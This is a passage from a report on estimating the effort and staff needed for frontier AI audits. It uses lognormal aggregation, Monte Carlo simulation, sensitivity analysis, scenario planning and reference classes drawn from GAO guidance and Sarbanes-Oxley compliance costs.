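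Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, got better results by giving models the detailed plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asking for 80% ranges for the effects. For five of the six models, between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results fell inside the ranges, close to the intended 80%. For the sixth and oldest model, GPT-5.1, the figure was 65.3%. Unlike the software professionals' ranges, the models' wider ranges also tended to have larger errors, so the width of a range gave some indication of how hard the result was to predict.

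Better models probably explain only part of the difference. Vivalt's questions were all of one kind, and each came with a written plan. Studies with longer plans tended to be easier to predict, which suggests that a model asked about an audit should get the full scope, the access terms and the task list. Even then, an audit may be more like the news questions with very large answers, where the models did badly, than like a published trial.

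AI has caught up with the best people at general forecasting. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time. But questions about audits are often conditional, such as how much longer the work would take if the developer withdrew grey-box access. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, about a year earlier models did significantly worse on conditional questions, and researchers are still measuring how much they have improved.

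A panel can reasonably include a language model as one more estimator, with its ranges recorded and scored like everyone else's. Asking the same model several times adds little and is no substitute for asking several experts, because Vivalt found an average correlation of 97% between a model's answers to identical requests. Models from different companies have also learned from much of the same text, which contains few records of how long audits take. If an evaluator has timesheets from past work, including them in the prompt may well improve the estimate more than adding another model would.

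## How to add up uncertain items

Stein and colleagues' worksheet puts each of the four largest tasks at 10 to 100 person-months. Adding the low ends and the high ends gives a total of 40 to 400 person-months, but that would be an 80 per cent range only if the four tasks always ran over or under together.

Suppose instead that the effort each task takes is independent of the others. Each has a 10% chance of taking less than 10 person-months, so the chance that all four do is 1 in 10,000. The total can also fall below 40 in other ways, for example if one task takes 12 and the others take 8 each. Under the assumptions set out below, the total would be below 40 in about 0.2% of audits and above 400 in about 4.5%, since one very large task can be enough to push it past 400. The range of 40 to 400 would contain the total in about 95% of audits, so it is too wide for an 80% range.

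To find the right range, an estimator needs to know how likely each value in a row is and how strongly the rows are correlated. The worksheet gives neither, so the estimator has to assume both.

### A lognormal distribution for each row

A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. A task with lognormal effort is as likely to take more than twice its median effort as less than half of it, and the same holds for any other ratio. A lognormal quantity is never negative and has a long tail of high values, which suits effort because it can overrun by far more than it can underrun. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020), total programme costs also tend to follow this shape.

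Two end points are enough to fix a lognormal distribution. For an 80 per cent range,

median = √(low × high)

σ = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ (2 × 1.2816)

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The number 1.2816 comes from the bell curve, where 10% of values lie more than 1.2816 standard deviations above the middle. For a range of 10 to 100 person-months, the median is about 31.6 person-months and σ is about 0.90.

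### Why adding the middle values gives too little

The mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Each of the four rows has a mean of 31.6 × 1.50, or about 47 person-months. The medians add up to about 126 person-months and the means to about 189.

Suppose a task takes 20 person-months in nine audits out of ten and 200 in the tenth. The median is 20, so a plan based on it would allow 200 person-months for ten audits, but they would take 380 on average. If a regulator ran twelve audits a year and planned with the medians of the four rows, it would hire 126 full-time staff for work that needs 189 on average.

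Means can be added whether or not the rows are related, but medians of skewed quantities can't. Adding the "most likely" values that estimators often ask for gives an even worse total. Each of the four rows has a most likely value, the peak of its distribution, of about 14 person-months. A budget of 56 person-months, the sum of these values, would be enough in about 1% of audits if the rows were independent, and in 18% if they moved together.

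GAO gives an example with much narrower ranges, in which each part of an unmanned aircraft has a minimum, most likely and maximum cost. For 32 aircraft, the most likely costs of the parts add up to $2.47 billion, but there is only about a 15% chance that this would be enough. The median total cost is $2.61 billion.

### Monte Carlo simulation

There is no exact formula for the distribution of a sum of lognormal quantities, except in special cases. The general method is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values for every item, adds them up and repeats this many times. It works for any shape of distribution and any mixture of items. For the four rows, the steps are:

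1. Choose a distribution for each row, here a lognormal with a median of 31.6 and σ of 0.90.
2. Choose how strongly the rows move together. A correlation of 0 between their logarithms means that they are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall in lockstep. Call this number ρ (rho).
3. Draw one random number C from a standard bell curve to represent causes that affect every row, and a separate number E for each row.
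4. Calculate z = √ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × E for each row. The row's effort is 31.6 × e^(0.90 × z).
5. Add up the four efforts and record the total.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, say 100,000 times, and sort the totals. The 10,000th and the 90,000th are the ends of the 80 per cent range.

In one example run with ρ = 0.5, C is 1.0 and the four values of E are 0.4, −0.8, 1.5 and −0.2. The rows come to about 77, 36, 155 and 53 person-months, a total of about 320. The third row is high partly because its own E is high and partly because C raised all four rows.

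The table gives the results in person-months for three levels of dependence.

| Dependence between the rows | Median | Mean | 80 per cent range | Budget with an 80% chance of being enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165 | 189 | 90–315 | 250 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between logarithms | 146 | 189 | 58–370 | 268 |
| Moving together | 126 | 189 | 40–400 | 269 |

Adding the end points is correct in the last case because all four rows reach their low ends in the same audits. The worksheet's other tasks add between 14 and 57 person-months, too little to change the conclusion.

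An estimator without simulation software can approximate the total with a single lognormal distribution that has the same mean and variance. For unrelated rows this gives 85 to 320, slightly different from the simulated range. *Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals* (2015) reports that this method is effective in the centre of the distribution, but that there is no known practical way to adapt it to values near zero. The two ranges here also differ most, in proportion, at the low end.

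The number of runs matters less than people may expect. With 10,000 runs, the upper end of the middle range in the table would typically be off by about 5 person-months. *Comonotonic and moment matching approximations for sums of lognormal random variables* (2026) tested faster formulas against 500,000 runs, but adding runs doesn't correct a poor guess about the rows.

### How far the rows move together

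The rows share some causes. If the client adds a threat model, the auditor may need more red-teaming, more tests of the model's tendencies and another study of its users. Poor access slows several kinds of test. A more capable system raises the figures in all four rows, because it might do more things and each takes longer to test.

Engineers have met the same problem in spacecraft and missiles. Harris, McRitchie and Smart (2023), in *One Number to Correlate Them All*, point out that a delay raises costs across most or all parts of a project, even parts with no direct connection. If n items have the same variance and the same correlation r between each pair, then

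variance of the total = n × variance of one item × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If 100 items have a true correlation of 0.2, an estimator who assumes they are independent will understate the standard deviation of the total by almost 80%. The error grows with the number of items, so splitting a task into ten parts and treating them as independent narrows the estimated range even though the estimator has learned nothing new about the work.

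The experts' errors are another shared cause, and perhaps the most important one. One small panel gave the same range for all four tasks. If its members tend to underestimate how long new kinds of test take, all four tasks will run over in the same audit.

Rows can also vary independently. For example, recruiting biologists for red-teaming can go wrong without affecting the recruitment of volunteers for a user study. Some rows may even move in opposite directions, as when an early test shows that a model lacks an ability and the auditor drops a later study of it, or when a fixed budget forces the auditor to take staff from one task to finish another.

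In the simulation above, a correlation of 0.5 means that shared causes account for half the variance of each row's logarithm. A single yes-or-no question with even odds could produce this correlation if one answer made every row about 3.6 times as large as the other answer would. Whether the audit covers three threat models or eleven could be such a question. A 30% chance that poor access doubles every row would account for only about an eighth of the variance, for a correlation of about 0.125.

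So a correlation of 0.5 seems reasonable while the scope is open, but it is probably too high once the client has settled the threats and the access. Each row's range should also narrow at that point. Nobody has measured these correlations for AI audits, but independence is hard to defend, and perfect correlation would require every cause of overruns to affect all four tasks equally.

Default correlations from other fields are also intermediate. *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis* (Smart, 2014) looks for the value that minimizes error when the true correlation could be anything from 0 to 1. For large projects, that value is about 0.25, 0.5 or 0.63, depending on the measure of error. These are correlations between the costs themselves, and a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the four rows equals about 0.4 on that scale. Smart's lowest default would give a range of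 about 65 to 355 person-months, and the highest about 50 to 385. The choice among reasonable defaults affects the range less than using any of them instead of zero.

### Staff and duration within a row

The same problem arises within rows that have separate ranges for staff and duration, such as the quality management review (one to three people for two to eight weeks), except that the estimator has to multiply the two. The estimator doesn't need a simulation for this, because multiplying quantities adds their logarithms, and the product of two lognormal quantities is exactly lognormal if their logarithms follow a joint bell curve. The medians are about 1.7 people and 4 weeks, so the median effort is about 6.9 person-weeks.

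| How staff and duration are related | 80 per cent range, person-weeks |
|---|---|
| Large teams also take longer | 2–24 |
| Unrelated | 2.9–17 |
| Large teams finish sooner | 6–8 |

The first and last lines assume a perfect relationship, and the right answer is probably between them. An elicitor can avoid the problem by asking for person-months directly and asking about calendar time separately.

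### GAO's advice on simulation and budgets

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examines how the US government spends public money, and uses its guide to judge other agencies' cost estimates. GAO published the current edition in March 2020, the first update of the 2009 original. GAO (2025) still listed that edition at a training workshop for cost estimators.

The guide recommends simulation and presents the result as an S curve, which shows the chance that the final cost will stay within each possible budget. Managers choose a level of confidence and read the matching budget off the curve. The contingency is the difference between that budget and the original single-figure estimate. In the aircraft example, 80% confidence required $2.79 billion, so the contingency was about $320 million.

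GAO names no confidence level as best practice. Many organisations budget for the mean, which usually falls between the 55th and 65th percentiles. GAO suggests that a level of 70% or 80% may suit a high-risk programme. For the four audit rows with a correlation of 0.5, the mean of 189 person-months is at about the 64th percentile. An auditor with a fixed-price contract for one audit might prefer the 80th percentile, which is 268 person-months.

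A regulator with many audits should be more careful about using that figure for each of them. GAO's *Cost Contingency* cites research showing that funding every programme in a portfolio at its 80th percentile can put the whole portfolio above its 95th. Twelve audits at 268 person-months each come to about 3,200. If overruns in different audits were unrelated, a budget of about 2,700 would give 80% confidence for the year, and 3,200 would give about 94%. However, an error that affects every audit, such as underestimating how long new tests take, will not average out.

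The guide advises never ignoring dependence between items. It mentions default correlations from 0.25 to 0.63, including 0.3 in a handbook by the Department of Defense and NASA. GAO's *Correlation between Cost Elements* adds that correlation matters at the 80th percentile but not much around the 50th. This holds for the aircraft, where adding a 90% correlation between related parts raised the 80th percentile by $24 million and the median by about $1 million. For the four audit rows, however, the median changes more than the 80th percentile. As dependence rises from none to complete, the median falls from 165 to 126, while the 80th percentile rises from 250 to 269. The rows are much more skewed than the aircraft's costs, so a rule of thumb from ordinary procurement can mislead an audit planner.

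The guide also offers a way to avoid guessing correlations. The estimator lists risks, such as late delivery of materials, and gives each a probability and an effect. Each risk is then assigned to the items it would affect, and when it occurs in a simulated run, it raises all of those items together. For the aircraft, this method put the 80th percentile at $3.08 billion instead of $2.79 billion. An audit estimator could treat late access to the model the same way.

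GAO warns that experts usually give ranges that are too narrow, and suggests treating their lowest and highest figures as the 15th and 85th percentiles. The Oxford experts were asked for 80 per cent ranges rather than extremes, but their ranges may well also be too narrow. Applying GAO's adjustment to the four rows would widen the table's middle range from 58–370 to about 50–490.

A simulation is also weaker if it leaves out part of the cost. GAO found that the Census Bureau had simulated only about 37% of the $12.5 billion cost of the 2020 census. The bureau added 10% to the remaining costs of the main years, but its officials could not justify that figure. An audit estimate that simulates staff effort and adds a flat 10% for computing would have the same fault.

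### Whether simulation makes guesses look precise

A critic could say that this method turns two guessed numbers per row into a detailed distribution that nobody has evidence for. *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (Ferson, 1996) gives an example in which one quantity lies between 0.2 and 0.4, another lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known about them. Their product must lie between 0.06 and 0.2. A simulation that treats all values of each quantity as equally likely will make the product look likely to be near the middle of that range, but nothing in the problem supports that.

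Dependence causes a similar difficulty. In another of Ferson's examples, the chance that the product of two lognormal quantities exceeds a threshold is 6.5% if they are independent, but could be anything from zero to 25% if nobody knows how they are related. Trying every correlation does not reveal the full range, because quantities with the same correlation can be related in many ways. Likewise, even 400 is not the highest possible upper end for the total of the four audit rows, because under some unusual patterns of dependence the total exceeds 400 in more than 10% of audits.

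Ferson is right that a simulated range is not a measured frequency, but the simpler methods make assumptions too. Adding the end points assumes that the items will all be low together or all be high together, and giving a single figure leaves out the uncertainty. A planner still has to set a budget, and simulation makes the assumptions explicit enough for someone else to change them. Ferson also accepts that assuming a distribution may be reasonable when the aim is to represent one unknown number, which is closer to what an evaluator does when pricing a single audit.

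The estimator can at least check how much the guesses matter. If each row followed a normal distribution instead of a lognormal with the same end points, the range for unrelated rows would be 130 to 310 person-months instead of 90 to 315, so the shape mainly affects the lower end. The normal distribution would also give each row a 6% chance of taking negative effort, which is a good reason to reject it. If the rows move together, the range is 40 to 400 whatever their shape. With inputs this rough, the middle case supports no more precision than "about 60 to 370 person-months, assuming moderate dependence".

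## Sensitivity analysis and scenarios

A range such as 60 to 370 person-months shows how far the total may be off, but not which assumption makes it so wide. Estimators find that out with a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the total changes when each assumption changes. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes this from uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain the result is overall. People often confuse the two. Of the 280 highly cited papers that Saltelli and colleagues reviewed, 24 contained only an uncertainty analysis, although the search had targeted papers on sensitivity.

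An estimate can lack a sensitivity analysis or a complete uncertainty analysis. GAO's *Sensitivity Analysis in Cost Estimating* describes a plan to spend almost $240 million on consolidating a US military intelligence centre at an air base in England. GAO gave the estimate a poor mark for credibility because nobody had checked how the cost would change with each assumption. GAO's *Conduct Risk And Uncertainty Analysis* describes a programme for which the Navy had modelled how costs might vary during design and construction, but not during the later phases, which made up about 75% of the programme's lifetime cost.

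### Changing one row at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one assumption at a time. According to GAO's *Steps in Performing a Sensitivity Analysis*, the estimator lists the assumptions, varies one between two set values while holding the others constant, and recalculates the total.

For the Oxford worksheet, a reasonable starting point is the sum of the rows' lognormal medians, about 154 person-months. The table shows how that total changes when one row moves to its low or high end.

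| Row | Range of the row | Total at the low end | Total at the high end | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | 10–100 | 132 | 222 | 90 |
| Propensity elicitation | 10–100 | 132 | 222 | 90 |
| Human-interaction tests | 10–100 | 132 | 222 | 90 |
| Systemic-impact tests | 10–100 | 132 | 222 | 90 |
| Judging the model evidence | 3–20 | 149 | 166 | 17 |
| Quality management review | 0.5–6 | 153 | 158 | 5.5 |
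| Managing the model evaluation | 2–5 | 153 | 156 | 3 |
| Data documentation | 1–4 | 153 | 156 | 3 |
| Data analysis | 1–4 | 153 | 156 | 3 |
| Security tests | 2–5 | 153 | 156 | 3 |
| Judging the security evidence | 1–3 | 153 | 155 | 2 |
| Risk management review | 0.25–2 | 154 | 155 | 1.75 |
| Each remaining row | | | | 1 or less |

Estimators often draw such a table as a tornado diagram, a stack of horizontal bars with the longest at the top. Here the diagram would have four equally long bars, one short bar and several even shorter ones.

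The quality management review has the widest relative range, with a high figure 12 times its low one, but it barely affects the total because the task is small. Moving every row below the top four from its low figure to its high one would change the total by only about 43 person-months, less than half the swing from red-teaming alone. An estimator with a week to improve the worksheet should spend it on the top four rows.

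The ranking is only as reliable as the ranges used to produce it. Nosbisch (2025), in *Implementing GAO Best Practices*, advises estimators to test ranges they can document, rather than an arbitrary percentage up or down. If every Oxford row were varied by 10% in each direction, red-teaming would appear to swing the total by about 6 person-months instead of 90, and the estimate for the whole audit would appear to be off by at most 15 person-months.

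### Assumptions outside the rows

The worksheet omits some of the most important assumptions, including the assurance level, the number of audits a year and the auditor's access to the model. These can multiply all or much of the total, whereas each row only adds to it.

Suppose a regulator oversees six companies and audits each twice a year. At 154 person-months per audit, the twelve audits need 154 full-time staff. The next table changes one assumption at a time from this baseline.

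| Assumption | Low case | High case | Staff needed | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full audits per company per year | 1 | 4 | 77–308 | 231 |
| Access | As the worksheet assumes | Poor, which doubles the four large rows | 154–280 | 126 |
| Assurance level | AAL-1 | The worksheet's audit | 30–154 | 124 |
| Red-teaming, for comparison | 10 person-months | 100 person-months | 132–222 | 90 |

All three matter more than any single row. Two major releases and twenty small updates could take as much work as four full audits, so four a year is not an extreme case. For the assurance level, the low case uses $600,000, the upper end of Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate for an AAL-1 audit. That would pay for 30 person-months at an assumed $20,000 each. At the same rate, the worksheet's audit would cost about $3.1 million, closer to what Brundage and colleagues suggest for a year at the two highest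 levels.

The figure for access is a guess, and poor access could also lower the total. Stein and colleagues' worksheet lists white-box access for propensity elicitation. An auditor refused that access might drop the task, which would save about 32 person-months per audit but leave the client knowing less about the model.

An outside assumption matters more than any row if it could raise the total of 154 by about 60%, or slightly more than 90. Few assumptions in ordinary procurement have such a large effect. For example, in GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers*, labour productivity affects many parts of the unmanned aircraft at once, but it multiplies their cost by only 0.97 to 1.05.

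### What changing one thing at a time misses

Neither table shows the effect of changing two assumptions together. This doesn't matter for the worksheet's rows, because the total is a sum and each row has the same effect whatever the others do. But yearly staffing is a product, so an extra audit adds more to it when each audit is large.

*Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) uses quantity times price as the simplest example of a case where varying one input at a time gives wrong results. It reviews 131 papers on investment under uncertainty and finds that 66% used this method and only four varied all inputs together.

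Suppose there will be either 6 or 24 audits a year, and each will take either 60 or 300 person-months. The staff needed are:

| | 60 person-months each | 300 person-months each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 audits | 30 | 150 |
| 24 audits | 120 | 600 |

From a baseline of 30 staff, more audits alone would add 90 staff, and larger audits alone would add 120. The worst case, in which both change, requires 600 staff, whereas adding the separate increases to the baseline gives only 240.

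Changing one assumption at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of assumptions grows. Saltelli and colleagues picture all possible combinations as a cube, with one dimension for each assumption and the starting point at the centre. This method reaches the middle of each face but never the corners, where the worst combinations are, so all the tested points lie within a sphere that just fits inside the cube. The sphere fills about half of the cube with three assumptions, but only 0.25% with ten.

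Variance-based sensitivity analysis varies all the assumptions together and divides the variance of the result among them. Its usual measures are Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues (2017), in *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index*, define two of them for each assumption X and result Y:

first-order index = variance of (the average of Y for each value of X) ÷ variance of Y

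total index = average of (the variance of Y when only X varies) ÷ variance of Y

The first-order index of an assumption X is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if X were known. The total index, which includes X's interactions with other assumptions, is the share that would remain, on average, if only X were still uncertain.

In the example, suppose the four cases are equally likely. The average is 225 staff and the variance is 48,825.

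1. With 6 audits the average is 90 staff, and with 24 it is 360. These two averages have a variance of 135² = 18,225, or 37% of the total variance.
2. With small audits the average is 75 staff, and with large ones it is 375. Their variance is 150² = 22,500, or 46%.
3. The remaining 8,100, or 17%, comes from the interaction, because many audits and large audits together need more staff than their separate effects suggest.

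The total indices are therefore 54% for the number of audits and 63% for their size. They add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction. If each assumption's first-order index equaled its total index, there would be no interactions, and changing one assumption at a time would be enough.

When there are more assumptions, a computer estimates the indices from the same kind of simulation that produces the range. This simple way of dividing the variance works only if the assumptions are independent, so an estimator who expects several rows to overrun together needs a more elaborate method.

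### What a pilot is worth

Once an estimator knows which assumptions matter, they can decide which to investigate. Suppose a red-teaming pilot takes one person-month and narrows the red-teaming row from 10–100 person-months to 20–60. Summing the low and high ends of all the rows then gives a range of 64 to 417 person-months instead of 54 to 457, which is narrower by 50. Knowing every row outside the top four exactly would narrow the range by only 43.

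The difference is much larger when measured by variance. If the rows are independent and lognormal, each of the four large ones accounts for about 25% of the variance of the total, and all the others together for less than 1%. A pilot that cut the ratio of red-teaming's high end to its low end from 10 to about 3 would remove about 17% of the total variance on average. But if a particular pilot showed that red-teaming would take 60 to 190 person-months, the row's range in person-months would be wider than before, though the planner would be better informed.

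A narrower range is useful only if it leads to a better decision. The value of information is the improvement a planner can expect from learning something before deciding. For example, suppose red-teaming will need either 20 or 80 person-months, with equal probability. Staff booked in advance cost $20,000 per person-month whether or not the auditor needs them, and contractors hired at short notice cost $50,000 per person-month.

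| Plan | Cost if 20 are needed | Cost if 80 are needed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book 20 | $0.4 million | $3.4 million | $1.9 million |
| Book 80 | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Know the answer, then book | $0.4 million | $1.6 million | $1.0 million |

Without more information, booking 80 is the better plan. Perfect information would save $600,000 on average, so no study of this question is worth more than that. A pilot that gave the right answer four times in five would reduce the average cost by $300,000, to $1.3 million. That saving is 15 times what the pilot would cost if it took one person-month.

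A pilot that was right only three times in five would be worth nothing. Even after a result of "20", there would still be a 40% chance of needing 80, so booking 20 would cost $1.6 million on average, no less than booking 80. Even a perfectly accurate pilot is worthless if the budget and plan can no longer change.

### Whether every unknown deserves a probability

All these calculations need probabilities. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, note that methods that vary all inputs together generally require a probability distribution for them. For some inputs, such as which dangerous capabilities will appear in next year's models, it is hard to see how to obtain a distribution.

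In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they don't. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, later developed ways to plan under what they call deep uncertainty. In *Shaping the next one hundred years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes recommend examining many plausible futures and looking for near-term actions that are robust across them. Applied to audits, the case for doing without probabilities runs roughly as follows:

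1. A probability is worth using only if it rests on past frequencies or on a model that experts broadly accept.
2. Neither exists for the question of which new capabilities will appear next year.
3. So any probability would be arbitrary, and one careful estimator might say 10% where another says 60%.
4. The best plan at 10% may be a very bad one at 60%.
5. Planners should therefore give such unknowns no probability, and choose a plan that does acceptably well in every plausible scenario.

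Premise 1 is too strict. Hardly anyone had past frequencies or an accepted model for red-teaming effort either, so the premise would rule out most of the Oxford ranges along with next year's capabilities. A defender could reply that those ranges are arbitrary too, but they reflect at least some experience of similar work.

Premise 2 is more convincing, although how convincing depends on the question. Forecasters can use trends to predict how well models will do on existing benchmarks. They have much less evidence for predicting whether a model will show an ability that nobody has thought of testing.

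Premise 4 is sometimes true, and an estimator can check it. In the red-teaming example, booking 80 person-months costs less on average than booking 20 if the chance of needing 80 is above 40%, and more if it is below. Two estimators who put that chance at 10% and 60% would therefore book different amounts. If their estimates were 50% and 90%, they would both book 80 person-months, and their disagreement would not affect the decision.

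One objection to the conclusion is that a budget implies a probability anyway. A regulator who budgets only 20 person-months is acting as if the chance of needing 80 were below 40%, even if the regulator refuses to give a figure. Omitting a scenario similarly implies that it is too unlikely to matter. GAO's *The Need for Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* acknowledges that something will always be unknowable, but still calls for cost estimates to account for risk and uncertainty.

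This objection is right that planners can't avoid a judgement, but the booking shows at most whether the regulator thinks the probability is above or below 40%. If the regulator had other motives, it doesn't show even that. Someone might book 80 because leaving models untested seems worse than wasting money, while thinking there is only a 20% chance of needing all 80.

Planners can therefore often ask only whether a new capability is more than 40% likely, which is easier than estimating how likely it is. When they can't answer even that with confidence, a robust plan is useful because its results depend less on the answer. Lempert and Popper describe a robust option as one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives whichever future occurs, though it need not be the best option in any future.

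### Three audit scenarios

A scenario is a stated set of conditions for which the estimator gives a separate range. The three scenarios below are for a regulator that oversees six companies. Their ranges are illustrative and start from figures already discussed, and the scenarios have no probabilities attached.

| | Familiar model | Major new model | Unexpected capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Known threats, existing tests, black-box access | All the worksheet's tasks, with scope and access settled | The same tasks, plus new tests for an ability nobody had planned for |
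| Person-months per audit | 15–30 | 120–260 | 200–420 |
| Audits a year | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Full-time staff | 8–15 | 120–260 | 300–630 |

The first range converts Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate for AAL-1 into person-months at $20,000 each. The second scenario assumes that each of the four large tasks takes 20 to 60 person-months, and the third assumes 40 to 100. Both assume moderate dependence between the rows. The third also includes one repeat audit per company after the new capability appears. The staff figures assume that all the audits in a year run high or low together.

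A single range covering all three scenarios would be 8 to 630 staff, an almost 80-fold difference that is too wide to be useful for hiring. With a separate range for each scenario, the regulator can see that most of the spread depends on which kind of year it will be, because the high figure in each range is only about twice the low one.

Kozlova and Yeomans point out that because scenarios change several inputs at once, readers can't tell which one caused the difference. Comparing the table's rows helps here. Between the second and third scenarios, the effort per audit rises by a factor of about 1.6 and the number of audits by 1.5, so the two contribute almost equally.

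### A staged commitment

A client who has to sign a contract before knowing which scenario will occur can commit in stages. For one audit, the contract might look like this:

1. The auditor starts with 30 person-months of work, which covers the existing tests and small pilots of the four large tasks.
2. If the model is a new generation, or if the pilots show that the existing tests don't work on it, the client releases up to 230 more.
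3. If the tests reveal a dangerous ability that no existing test can measure, the client releases up to another 160.

The client also pays a retainer to keep staff available for the second and third stages. Suppose it is 10% of the price of those 390 person-months, or $780,000. The next table compares this contract with two fixed ones, using a typical amount of work for each scenario.

| Contract | Familiar model (20 person-months) | Major new model (180) | Unexpected capability (290) |
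|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 30 person-months | $0.6 million | $0.6 million, with 150 person-months of work not done | $0.6 million, with 260 not done |
| Fixed, 420 person-months | $8.4 million | $8.4 million | $8.4 million |
| Staged | $1.4 million | $4.4 million | $6.6 million |

With perfect foresight, the client would pay $0.4 million, $3.6 million or $5.8 million, depending on the scenario. The staged contract costs at most about $1 million more than that and leaves no work undone in all three scenarios. It costs more than the large fixed contract only if the audit needs more than 381 person-months. The small fixed contract is better if the client is sure the model is familiar, because the client would then get nothing for the retainer.

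The retainer pays for flexibility. Kozlova and Yeomans describe real options, a field that values the freedom to delay, expand or abandon a project when more information arrives. Policies can also include this kind of flexibility. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) give the example of a climate policy with a safety valve that keeps emissions cuts from becoming too expensive. Similarly, an audit contract could set a spending limit at which the auditor must stop and list the remaining tests, so that the client can decide whether to pay for them.

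Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year and look at training runs and releases when they happen, while automated systems would monitor the models' behaviour continuously. A regulator could employ permanent staff for the regular reviews and keep outside specialists on retainer for the rest.

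However, staging gives both the auditor and the client a financial interest in the findings. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay should not depend on the results, but under this contract the auditor earns up to $3.2 million more after finding a new dangerous ability. The client has an incentive to deny that the finding meets the conditions for further payment. The contract should therefore define those conditions before work starts and let someone with no financial interest decide whether the auditor's evidence meets them.

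There also have to be enough qualified people to do the reserved work. Doing all 390 reserved person-months within six months would take 65 people, more than METR's staff. If several companies' models showed the same new ability at once, the same few specialists might be needed under all of their contracts. A regulator can check for this by adding up the reserved work across all the contracts and comparing it with the number of qualified people, instead of assuming that each auditor can keep its promise independently of the others.

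## Checking the estimate against other audit regimes

Every range in the three scenarios starts from a list of tasks, so the ranges all leave out work that nobody thought to list. An estimator can look for such gaps by taking the outside view, judging a plan by the results of similar past projects.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the idea with Amos Tversky, illustrated it with a school textbook he helped write. The team expected to finish in one and a half to two and a half years, but it took them eight. After they gave their estimates, one member, an expert on school curricula, recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He had not thought of this when giving his own estimate, which was as short as everyone else's.

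### Reference-class forecasting

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky propose a procedure for correcting an estimate:

1. Choose a reference class, a set of similar past cases.
2. Find the average and the spread of their results.
3. Estimate the new case from its own details.
4. Judge how well such estimates have predicted results in the past, as a correlation between 0 and 1.
5. Move the estimate towards the average of the class:

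corrected estimate = class average + correlation × (own estimate − class average)

Suppose past audits took 40 person-months on average and an evaluator expects the next one to take 20. If the correlation between past estimates and results is 0.5, the corrected estimate is 30. If the correlation is zero, the evaluator should ignore the 20 and use 40. This correction assumes that estimates vary about as much as results do.

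Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this into a routine method called reference-class forecasting. It uses the percentage overruns of past projects, so the projects can differ in size. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) found that 258 transport projects had cost 28% more than planned on average, with rail projects costing 45% more and almost nine in ten projects going over. For the British government, Flyvbjerg then calculated that planners of a new railway should add 40% to their estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. For a planned tram line in Edinburgh, the 57% addition raised the estimate from £255 million to £400 million, while the planners' own contingency had raised it to only £320 million.

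There is some evidence that the method works better than the alternatives. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared it on real projects with simulation and with forecasts based on progress to date, and it predicted both cost and time most accurately.

Too few frontier AI audits have been recorded to form a reference class, so the estimator has to use one from another field. Financial audits are similar to AI audits in structure, nuclear inspections in stakes, and software projects in the skills they require. The closest cases, such as the investigation at OpenAI, are too few to show how much outcomes vary. A broader class has more cases, but they resemble an AI audit less.

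The most useful reference class depends on the question. First estimates for other new audit duties can help an estimator judge how wrong a first estimate is likely to be. Existing regulators are the better class for estimating how many staff a regulator needs.

### The regulator's estimates for Section 404

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a new audit duty for US public companies. Section 404(a) requires management to assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting, which are the checks that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment. This is close to what the White House accord calls for from AI companies.

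When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had to estimate the burden of its new rules, it started with five extra hours of work for each annual and quarterly filing, according to the magazine CFO. Intel wrote to the agency that this was too low by a factor of at least 100. Seven other commenters also objected, but few offered their own figure, and none offered one that would suit companies of all sizes.

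The SEC raised the estimate for an annual filing to 383 hours in the final rule, published in the Federal Register (2003). This was about 77 times the original, and the SEC put the cost at $91,000 per company. The 383 hours are a three-year average. The SEC assumed that the second and third years would each take 75% less work than the first, so the first year alone comes to about 766 hours and each later year to about 190. It also assumed that employees would do three quarters of the work at $200 an hour and outside professionals the rest at $300. With quarterly reports included, the total was $1.24 billion a year for about 13,600 companies.

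### What companies expected and what they paid

Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of senior finance staff, surveyed companies four times as they prepared for the new duty.

| Survey | Companies | Average hours | Average first-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | 83 | about 6,000 | |
| January 2004 | 321 | about 15,300 | $1.93 million |
| July 2004 | 224 | about 30,700 | $3.14 million |
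| March 2005 | 217 | about 35,100 | $4.36 million |

The May 2003 figures come from Journal of Accountancy's *Compliance* (2004), and most of those for the two 2004 surveys come from Treasury & Risk. The first three surveys asked companies what they expected compliance to cost. *Public Companies Find SarbOx Compliance Expensive* (Schwartz, 2005) reported that the last survey asked what the first year had cost. The average in that survey was 48 times the SEC's $91,000.

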